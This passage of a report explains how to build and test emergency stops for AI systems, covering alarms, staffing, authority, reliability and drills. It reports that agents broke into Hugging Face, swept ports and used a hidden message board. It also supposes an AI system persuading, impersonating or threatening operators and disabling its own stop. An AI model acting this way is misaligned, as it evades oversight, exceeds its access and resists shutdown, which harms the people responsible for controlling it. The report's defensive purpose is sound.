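The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Operators should therefore be able to check the screen against the direct instruments at a glance, with the power gauge mounted beside the power figure the servers report. The report also notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. New operators should therefore start on a training display that is sometimes wrong, unlike Dratsch's readers, whose first ten suggestions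 were all correct.

#### Alarm overload

Operators can also miss a danger because they receive more warnings than they can assess. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The presidential commission that investigated the accident noted that the plant had no way to suppress unimportant alarms. Knight Capital's staff likewise ignored 97 emails before its trading system began placing unintended orders.

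Suppose the data hall's monitoring software checks 100,000 agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. The operators would get 100 false alarms a day, or 50 in a 12-hour shift. At ten minutes each, checking them would take more than eight hours of the shift. If a real emergency happens once in ten years, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be correct roughly 365,000 times before being wrong once.

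The console should therefore receive only a few kinds of alarm, each with a prescribed response, and the rest should go to engineers. OpenAI adopted a similar division after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to its technical report on the incident, only the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a theft could continue for an hour.

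### Hesitating

OpenAI staff had seen the company's agents misbehave weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries one network port after another to see which respond. Responders traced it to a security evaluation whose agents were using a shared software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

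On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the software store, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that another internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

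Whatever the on-call staff's reasons were, on 27 June they could see what they would lose by stopping, while the harm was still two weeks away. Many operators would face the same imbalance. If a false trip costs the data hall $5 million and a failed stop would cost $1 billion, the company should want the operator to press the button whenever the chance of a real emergency exceeds about one in 200. The operator has different incentives. After a false trip, everyone knows who pressed the button and what it cost, and a justified stop may look exactly like a false trip because the disaster never happens. An operator who expects blame for any stop may wait until an emergency is almost certain.

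A written rule such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit can make stopping the default when operators are in doubt. OpenAI is also specifying who may stop a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. An operator at the data hall needs the same clarity, plus a written promise that nobody will punish a stop made in good faith. When an alarm sounds and nobody presses the button, managers should investigate as thoroughly as they would a false trip, or operators will learn that doing nothing is safer for them.

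### Persuasion, deception and coercion

An AI system that cannot block the stop command might try to persuade the operator not to give it. The best evidence on how persuasive AI has become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

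| Human persuaders | Their experience or preparation | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they chose | 4.6 |

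The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising with the AI that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

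These results do not show that an AI system could talk a trained operator out of a stop. The participants were paid volunteers who risked nothing by changing their opinions. An operator has a procedure to follow and would know that the text might come from the system under suspicion. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test people in that position, and they caution that people who would not volunteer for such conversations may respond differently. They also found that the effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but the AI system would need to delay the operator for only a few minutes.

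The study suggests that a site should not count on the operator, or a colleague in the room, to win an argument with the AI system. The operator should not argue with it at all. A one-way link helps because the AI system receives no replies, so it cannot adapt its case to the operator's doubts. The console can show only numbers and alarms, leaving the model's explanations for analysts to read after the stop. Shorter messages alone would not be enough, since the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

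The AI system may also reach the operator by phone or email, or through a colleague who uses the model as an assistant. It could imitate a manager's voice and say the alarm is a test. The site therefore needs a rule that no message from outside the room can cancel a required stop, whoever appears to have sent it. If a caller instead asks for a stop, the operator can ring back on a number from a printed list to verify the request, but may press the button first if the danger seems real.

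Someone may threaten an operator's family, and no rule protects the operator against that. The site therefore needs a second person who can press another stop button in a different place. It should also keep the duty roster on paper or on a computer the AI system cannot read, so the system cannot find out whom to threaten.

### Absent and hostile operators

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people after allowing for holidays and illness. Gaps are most likely at the change of shift, so the outgoing operator should stay until the incoming one has signed the log and read the open warnings. The log should include odd behaviour that caused no harm, because OpenAI observed such behaviour in late May and the observation did not reach the people who needed it in July.

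OpenAI is also building a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time. The data hall could do the same for the few most serious alarms. At the waterworks, a chlorine alarm could switch the pump to its fixed dose if nobody answers within five minutes.

A fire alarm can empty the control room, and someone who wants to keep the AI system running could set one off deliberately. American nuclear plants must have equipment outside the control room that lets staff shut down the reactor promptly. In the data hall, a second button can go in the gatehouse, wired in series with the first. If nobody can reach that button, the operator should press the first one before leaving. At the waterworks, the second button should be outside the building, because a chlorine leak could make the inside dangerous.

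The operator may also be the threat. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit, using a door meant to stop hijackers, and flew the airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A locked control room similarly keeps colleagues from reaching the button when the operator inside is hostile. The gatehouse button also solves this problem, as long as the operator cannot disable it from inside. The relay cabinet should therefore be outside the control room, and no operator should have its key.

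### One person or two

After the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation regulator recommended always having two people in the cockpit. A second person at the data hall would make the emergency stop more reliable if either person could press the button, but less reliable if both had to. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of failing to act in a real emergency, independently of the other. The chance of no stop is 0.05², or 0.25%, if either can press the button, and 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, if both must.

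False trips change in the opposite direction. The table assumes that each person also has a 5% chance of wrongly pressing the button when an alarm is doubtful. It assumes four doubtful alarms a year and one real emergency every ten years. A false trip again costs $5 million and a failed stop $1 billion. All these figures are invented.

| Who must press | No stop in a real emergency | False trip on a doubtful alarm | Average yearly cost |
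|---|---|---|---|
| One person, alone on shift | 5% | 5% | $6.0 million |
| Both of two people | 9.75% | 0.25% | $9.8 million |
| Either of two people | 0.25% | 9.75% | $2.2 million |

Letting either person stop the system is by far the cheapest rule, even after the company pays five more operators perhaps $750,000 a year in total. Requiring both people to act would be better only if a failed stop cost less than $200 million.

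Two people who watch the same screen and talk to each other do not fail independently. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing to act. If one percentage point of that comes from causes they share, such as a misleading display, the chance that neither acts rises from 0.25% to about 1.2%. The second person should therefore sit elsewhere, perhaps in the gatehouse, with separate instruments. A junior operator must also be free to press the button while a senior one is still objecting.

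One person should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should require two people to agree, because a mistaken restart is worse than a delay. If each person has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a restart, requiring both lowers the chance of a mistake to 0.25%. The reset button can have two key switches, with one key held by someone outside the shift and outside the team that earns money from the model.

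The waterworks cannot afford a second operator at night. Since the fixed dose does little harm, the waterworks can let any employee on site press the button and have the on-call operator and a manager approve the return to automatic control.

### Who should hold the authority

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger the kill switches that lawmakers want. The candidates are the model's developer, the operator of the site where it runs, and the government.

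The developer and the government can disagree, as they did in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Former White House AI adviser David Sacks, describing the government's side, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon usable. He said officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

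Supporters of government authority doubt that a company will always shut down its own product in time. Representative Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, accepts that companies may sometimes have to shut down their own systems. But he thinks officials are very unlikely to act fast enough to stop an intrusion and far more likely to misuse the power. He also fears that companies would do only what the law required and stop competing on safety. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government has rejected calls for a kill switch.

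Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments should be able to block a frontier model that independent assessors found unacceptably risky, but he also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible but criticises its lack of standards. He says Congress should set those standards if the government intends to switch models on and off.

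The argument for having the site operator run the console is that its staff are beside the breakers and can act quickly, without persuading anyone in another organisation. But they may know little about the model, and a data centre that rents out servers would risk a lawsuit if it cut off a customer by mistake. A developer would also rather suspend one account than lose a whole data hall.

A stop that lasts weeks is also much harder to justify than one that lasts an hour. The government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). CEPA, a think tank, argues that the shutdown, which was meant to prevent attacks, hurt cyber defenders. Rasser says in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the United States lacks both a standard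 process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies.

Much of the dispute is therefore about long shutdowns and restarts. The person at the console needs the authority to stop the system in the first few minutes, because a weights theft may leave only 180 seconds to act, and even a government order that takes effect the same evening comes too late. The developer and the government can each have the right to request a stop and to take part in the decision to restart.

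#### What written triggers settle in advance

The developer and the site can agree beforehand on the readings that require a stop and write them into their contract. The operator then doesn't have to judge the model or call a lawyer. The limits below are examples for the two sites.

| Trigger | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Outbound traffic at the data hall stays above the agreed limit for 60 seconds | Press at once |
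| The monitors report a breach of a critical security boundary | Press after 5 minutes unless someone has shown that the alarm is false |
| The developer or a named official asks for a stop | Ring back on the printed number, then press |
| Chlorine at the waterworks stays above 3 or below 0.3 milligrams per litre for 5 minutes | Press at once |
| The operator believes the system is dangerous for any other reason | May press at once, without permission |

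Written triggers also make it easier to assign blame fairly, since an investigator can compare the log with the list. In the dispute over Fable, an agreed test, with an agreed tester and a deadline for a fix, would have left the two sides less to argue about. Written triggers would not have resolved the whole dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was.

No list of triggers can cover everything a capable model might do. OpenAI found that agents can behave in ways that fit neither its safety nor its security categories. A responder who finds a port sweep inside a test network alarming, for example, should be able to stop the run without first convincing anyone else, even if the sweep matches no trigger.

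## Measuring reliability and testing the stop

An emergency stop may go years without use, so its owner cannot judge it by its record. Safety engineers estimate how often it would fail when needed, using the fault rates of its parts and the time between tests. This estimate helps a site decide which improvements to pay for, but it is of little use in predicting whether the stop would work during an attack, so the site needs other evidence for that.

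### The average probability of failure on demand

The usual measure of reliability is the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), the chance that a safety device does not work when someone needs it. In their Norwegian University of Science and Technology lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand also define it as the average share of time the device is out of order. They prefer it for devices that people need less than once a year, which fits an emergency stop.

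Hidden faults matter most. A broken wire in the data hall's circuit stops the servers, so everyone notices. A contactor that has welded shut changes nothing until someone presses the button or carries out a proof test, a periodic test that reveals such faults. If hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and T hours pass between proof tests, the chance of a fault in one interval is about λT. The fault can begin at any point, so on average it lasts for half the interval. For a single channel, therefore,

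PFDavg ≈ λT ÷ 2.

If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one fault in about 114 years, and staff test the channel once a year (T = 8,760 hours), the result is 4.4 × 10⁻³. The stop would be out of order for an average of 38 hours a year, so it would fail in about one emergency in 230.

A site can't confirm a fault rate this low from its own tests. A channel with ten times this rate would still have a 42% chance of passing ten yearly tests in a row. λ has to come from the manufacturer or from records pooled across many sites.

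With two channels, either of which can stop the system, both must be faulty for the stop to fail. But some faults affect both at once. If β is the share of faults common to both channels,

PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² ÷ 3 + βλT ÷ 2.

The first term covers separate faults that happen to overlap. The second covers common causes, modelled as one extra part that can disable the whole stop by itself. The fuller formulas in IEC 61508-6, which the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out, also account for faults that equipment detects in itself and for repair time.

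IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts the results into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers a PFDavg from 10⁻² up to 10⁻¹, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The table uses the same fault rate and yearly tests throughout.

| Arrangement | Common faults (β) | PFDavg | Time out of order per year | Level by this figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 38 hours | 2 |
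| Two channels, either can stop | 0% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 minutes | 4 |
| Two channels, either can stop | 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 hours | 3 |
| Two channels, either can stop | 50% | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 19 hours | 2 |
| Three channels, any two can stop | 5% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 hours | 3 |

To qualify for a level, equipment must have a good reliability figure and also meet the standard's rules for how engineers design it and how many faults it must tolerate.

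### What shared equipment takes away

Two fully independent channels would be about 170 times as reliable as one. If they share 5% of their faults, the improvement falls to a factor of 18, and if they share half, it falls to a factor of two. Even at 5%, shared faults cause 90% of the remaining failures. A third channel would therefore add little reliability, and the money is better spent on removing the faults the first two share.

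Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* distinguishes the root cause of a common cause failure from its coupling factor. If damp corrodes two relays in the same cabinet, the damp is the root cause and the shared cabinet is the coupling factor. The site may not be able to keep out all damp, but it can put the relays in different rooms.

A third channel can still help prevent false trips in the data hall. If it takes any two of the three channels to stop the servers, one broken wire raises an alarm but does not disconnect the customers. The stop remains almost as reliable as with two channels.

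The number of breakers matters more. The hall has ten, and each one that stays closed leaves 25 servers running. If each breaker has the fault rate used above, the chance that at least one fails to open is about 4.3%, which is only level 1. Adding a second breaker in series with each one reduces this to about 0.24%, assuming β is 5%.

Testing more often also helps. A single channel that staff test every month has a PFDavg of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, not much worse than two channels with a yearly test. But this figure assumes that the monthly test covers the whole channel. If it checks only the button and relay, where 60% of the faults arise, and staff open the breaker only in the yearly test, the PFDavg is about 2.0 × 10⁻³, more than five times as high.

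Repairs can undo the benefit of a second channel. Lundteigen and Rausand analyze a two-channel system that takes a month to repair. If technicians disconnect both channels to fix one, the average probability of failure on demand rises by 1.46 × 10⁻³, which is 57 times the contribution from hidden faults. Technicians should leave the healthy channel in service or keep the AI system stopped until the repair is complete.

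### Adding the operator

The figures so far cover only the command and the cut. Lundteigen and Rausand add up the failure probabilities of a safety system's parts, because the system fails if any of them does. The operator's failure probability belongs in that sum too. Suppose the operator fails to act in time in 10% of emergencies. This assumption is more pessimistic than the 5% used earlier for hesitation, because it also covers noticing too late.

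| Hardware | People | Chance that the stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | One operator | 10.4% |
| Two channels, β = 5% | One operator | 10.0% |
| Two channels, β = 5% | Two operators, either of whom can press | 1.0% |

The second channel makes the hardware 18 times as reliable but improves the overall result by only 0.4 percentage points, while a second operator who fails independently of the first improves it by nine points. With one operator, the stop does not reach level 1 with either one channel or two. A supplier's "level 3" rating for an emergency stop describes the button, relay and contactors, so a buyer should not expect the whole stop path to perform that well.

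### When faults are not random

The formulas assume that faults arise by chance and are unrelated to the emergency. Lundteigen and Rausand require the safety system to work independently of the controls of the equipment it protects. An AI system that can reach its own stop path breaks this condition because it could cause the emergency and disable the stop at the same time.

Suppose the data hall has two remote shutdown channels with a calculated PFDavg of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, but both take their commands from the same management server. If the AI system controls that server in 1% of emergencies, the stop fails about 1% of the time, roughly forty times as often as calculated. Engineers can't look up the probability of losing the server in a manufacturer's data, because it depends on what the model can do, and the next model may be more capable.

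Software also makes reliability harder to measure, even without an attacker. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that PFDavg is mainly a hardware measure, built around proof tests and repairs. A program in a safety function is better modelled as having a fixed chance of failure each time it is used. A yearly test can find a worn relay, but it doesn't lower the chance that a flawed program on a command console will fail.

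If an attacker could reach the stop path, the site needs to test it with attacks instead of relying on an estimated probability of failure. A team tries to block the stop, trigger it falsely, close the breakers after a stop and put false readings on the operator's screen. The team should start with what the AI system already has, including administrator accounts on its servers, access to company documents and the help of a capable agent. A failed attack shows only that this team did not succeed in the time it had, so the site should repeat the test whenever it installs a much stronger model.

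Inspectors also have to look for hidden connections in the cables and breakers. Their findings go into a file of evidence that the stop path is separate. The file contains drawings, photographs, part numbers and the list of shared items that the site has accepted. It should also record a test in which staff flood the AI system's network with traffic, then disconnect it completely, and check each time that the button still opens a breaker. Any repair can make this evidence out of date.

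### A test programme

The tests below are ordered from least to most demanding. A site should fix any problems a test reveals before starting the next.

| Test | What failure looks like | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Components | A contact sticks, a breaker opens late, or the relay resets despite a fault | Part numbers, opening times, name of the tester |
| 2. Full cut under load | A gauge stays above zero, or data still leave on some link | Load beforehand, and seconds from the press to zero on every gauge and link |
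| 3. Loss of each support service | The button stops working, or the screen keeps showing old readings | The service removed and everything else that failed with it |
| 4. Unannounced drill | The operator misses the alarm, asks for permission or searches for the procedure | Times of the alarm, the decision and the hand on the button |
| 5. Operation without the AI system | The chlorine level leaves its limits, or a customer has no fallback | Time to stable manual operation, readings, names of those who took part |
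| 6. Controlled restart | Equipment starts before anyone approves it, or an agent resumes its old task | Who approved each step, the order of steps, lost or damaged data |

#### Components and the full cut

In the component test, staff press every button and time every breaker. They also create faults on purpose, such as bypassing one of the button's two contacts and checking that the relay does not reset after the next press.

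The full cut has to happen at normal load, with the batteries charged and the generators ready to start. A breaker that opens easily when the servers are idle may not interrupt the full current. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook, 2010 Edition* (2010), a Norwegian guide to calculating the reliability of safety systems, has a separate category for failures that a proof test does not reveal, which it calls "test independent failures". An unrealistically easy test leaves more of them undiscovered.

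Batteries inside the equipment are easy to miss. IBM's *Unit emergency power off* describes a server with its own emergency switch and an optional internal battery. Engineers can connect the room's emergency button to that switch so that one press disconnects both the battery and the power cords. The test should show whether the button and switch are connected.

Staff must also check what happens outside the hall. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells agents to stop and then verifies that they have no system access and are doing nothing. It also recommends testing agents as a team, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had achieved things together that tests of individual agents could miss. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* adds that stopping an agent may not cancel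 a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. To test for this, staff could have a few agents place harmless orders with a dummy supplier and see which orders still go through after the stop.

Work can also move elsewhere. After OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August 2026, their share of its computing fell by 59.2% in a week while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI made that shift deliberately, but in a stop test, a similar rise at another data hall could mean that the service has automatically redirected the work the operator meant to stop.

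#### Loss of support services

Staff remove one service at a time, such as the login server, the cooling controls or the console's mains supply, and press the stop button each time. A diagram is no substitute for this test, as an accident at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State shows. On 29 August 2025, an inverter blew in one of the laboratory's uninterruptible power supplies and took 1.2 megawatts offline. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025) reports that this also shut down every chiller and water pump. Staff noticed the problem only when the diesel generators started, and they had to switch off more computers to reduce the heat after the data centre overheated.

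At the data hall, the same dependence would cause damage if a stop shut down the cooling pumps along with the servers. A test that cuts each supply in turn would reveal the problem while engineers are standing by.

#### Unannounced drills

A drill must measure the operator's response without disconnecting customers. One way is for a supervisor to enter the control room just as a simulated alarm begins, watch without speaking, and catch the operator's hand before it reaches the button. The stop keeps working throughout, so the operator can still use it in a real emergency. This is less convenient than bypassing the button for the drill, but it avoids the risk that someone forgets to remove the bypass.

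Drills are also the only direct evidence of the operator's failure rate, but this evidence accumulates slowly. The site needs 29 successful drills in a row to show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below 10%. At one drill a month, that takes almost two and a half years. Because the drills are spread over all the shifts, the result describes the team rather than any one person.

#### Operation without the AI system

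At the waterworks, staff switch the pumps to their fixed dose and run the plant by hand for 24 hours. The shift should include someone who has never worked without the AI controller. The first attempt may take much longer than the manual assumes, because staff have to find the old settings and relearn how the plant reacts when demand rises in the morning.

The company that runs the data hall has to find out how much of its work depends on the model. If its engineers use the model to read logs or write repair scripts, they may be unable to investigate the incident that made them stop it. The engineers should spend a day without the model, and customers with critical services should switch to their fallback on the same day.

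#### Restarting

Staff should first restart one section of the hall with its outside links still disconnected, then check the data and stored tasks before reconnecting it. OpenAI followed a similar order in a real emergency. The Next Web reports that on 20 July 2026 the company shut down the service that ran containers (isolated environments for programs) for training, and later restored it with restrictions. After its September pause, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

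A sudden power cut can also leave data unusable for a restart. Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory, tells staff to call a database expert as soon as possible after a power failure in its control-system computer room, because databases can become corrupt if they aren't shut down properly. Operators of the data hall can shut down its databases properly before a test, but the test then won't show how well they recover from a real stop. At least one test should therefore cut the power to a copy of a working database.

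### What a full test costs

A full test takes a few hours of staff time at the waterworks, but it interrupts service at the data hall. Suppose a planned cut there costs $1 million, compared with $5 million for a false trip, because customers have had time to move their work. As before, an emergency occurs once in ten years and a failed stop costs $1 billion.

| Breakers | Yearly loss from failed stops, test every year | Test every two years | Extra loss from the longer interval |
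|---|---|---|---|
| Ten single breakers | $4.3 million | $8.4 million | $4.1 million |
| Ten pairs in series, β = 5% | $0.24 million | $0.53 million | $0.29 million |

Testing every second year saves $500,000 a year, but with single breakers the extra risk costs eight times as much. With paired breakers, the longer interval is slightly cheaper overall. The calculation covers only random faults, so the hall would still need a full cut after any major change to its power supply or network.

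The site can also test one breaker a month while the other nine sections carry the load. Most customers would notice nothing, and each breaker would open more than once a year. These partial tests can't show that a single press opens all ten breakers, or that the service stops instead of moving to the sections still running. The best time for the first full cut is before the hall has any customers.

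### Accidental false trips

Many data centres already have an emergency power-off button for use in fires, and its history is discouraging. Miller (2007), in *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button*, reports figures that Richard Sawyer, a data-centre engineer, collected from makers of backup power supplies. One maker recorded 20 incidents involving the button between January 2002 and June 2003, or 13% of all failures of its power supplies in that period. Another attributed 26% of failures from human error to the button, and the people involved were often suppliers, delivery staff or cleaners. At one large financial institution, a delivery person trying to open a door found a grey button and a red one, and pressed the red one, which was the emergency power-off.

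These figures are more than twenty years old and come from only two manufacturers. Accidents have continued, however. On the evening of 29 August 2021, the control centre of the New York subway lost power, and trains across half the system came to a standstill. Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* summarises two engineering reports on what happened:

- At 8:25 p.m. the electricity supply dipped, and several pieces of mechanical equipment stopped soon afterwards.
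- At 9:06 p.m. everything connected to one power distribution unit went dark because someone had pressed its emergency button.
- At 10:30 p.m. staff reset the unit's breakers.
- At 11:15 p.m. all the control centre's systems were working again.

The power-off button blamed for the New York City subway failure had no protective cover. Investigators inferred from equipment logs and the manufacturer's assessment that someone had pressed it, according to extracts in Donelan's *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)* (2021). The Associated Press's *NYC subway breakdown blamed on power off button being hit* reports that they saw a "strong possibility" that the press was accidental. The failure stranded more than 600 passengers on about 80 trains, and many climbed down onto the tracks, which prolonged the disruption because crews had to search the tunnels (Newsday).

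Resetting the breakers after someone pressed the button took 84 minutes. One of the engineering firms blamed the delay on poorly organised maintenance and the lack of a proper system for monitoring the power supply. In the data hall, staff could see at once which button someone had pressed if the console had a lamp for each button beside the breaker lamps.

Sawyer recommends a cover with an alarm, cameras, and signs in the language that the cleaners speak. TechTarget's *emergency power off (EPO) button* also recommends a clear lift-up cover, preferably with an alarm. Sawyer also wants pressing the button to be a deliberate process with several steps, but that goes too far for an AI emergency stop, which a single action should trigger. A lift-up cover is a reasonable compromise. It adds about a second for the operator and protects against accidental presses, such as by an elbow or by delivery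 staff, but not against a deliberate false trip.

The fire button is also a poor substitute for the AI stop. It may shut off the cooling and log storage, which should stay on, and leave the outside links connected until their equipment loses power. If a hall has both buttons, they should look different and be mounted far apart from each other and from the door release.

### What AI developers have published

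As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published the results of a test in which it stopped a frontier model under load. OpenAI has come closest, announcing on 9 November a system that tracks the jobs running its models across its research computers and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output.

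*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how the stop works. Control Room gives each research job an identifier. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and after a stop it refuses the request. The stop takes 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request, as with a heartbeat stop. The Insider reports that this refusal on failure already covered research on frontier models and was due to reach other research within days. It also reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

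Control Room is a network-reachable stop that cuts only the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research job may keep running. A copying script that an agent had already started could therefore keep sending data. Even if the script stopped too, a 10 Gbit/s link could transfer about 44 GB in 35 seconds.

CIOL also points out that OpenAI has published no independent measurements under different operating conditions, and no figures for how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms. The 35-second limit is the company's own figure. To present it as a test result, OpenAI would have to report the number of trials, the load, the slowest stop and anything that kept running.

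Outside assessors have begun to ask about drills. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looks for a full live emergency drill within the past 12 months, a written response plan with a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. At least one entry in its *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) reads "No public control plan found". The institute also asked companies to tick the measures they had taken in a questionnaire, *Survey Responses* (2025), but these self-reported answers are weaker evidence than a log that an outsider can check.

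The institute's technical criterion, whether a company can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, is also much looser than an emergency stop needs. In that time, even a 1 Gbit/s link could carry more than five copies of the weights out of the data hall. The companies' own safety frameworks do not make up for this. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.
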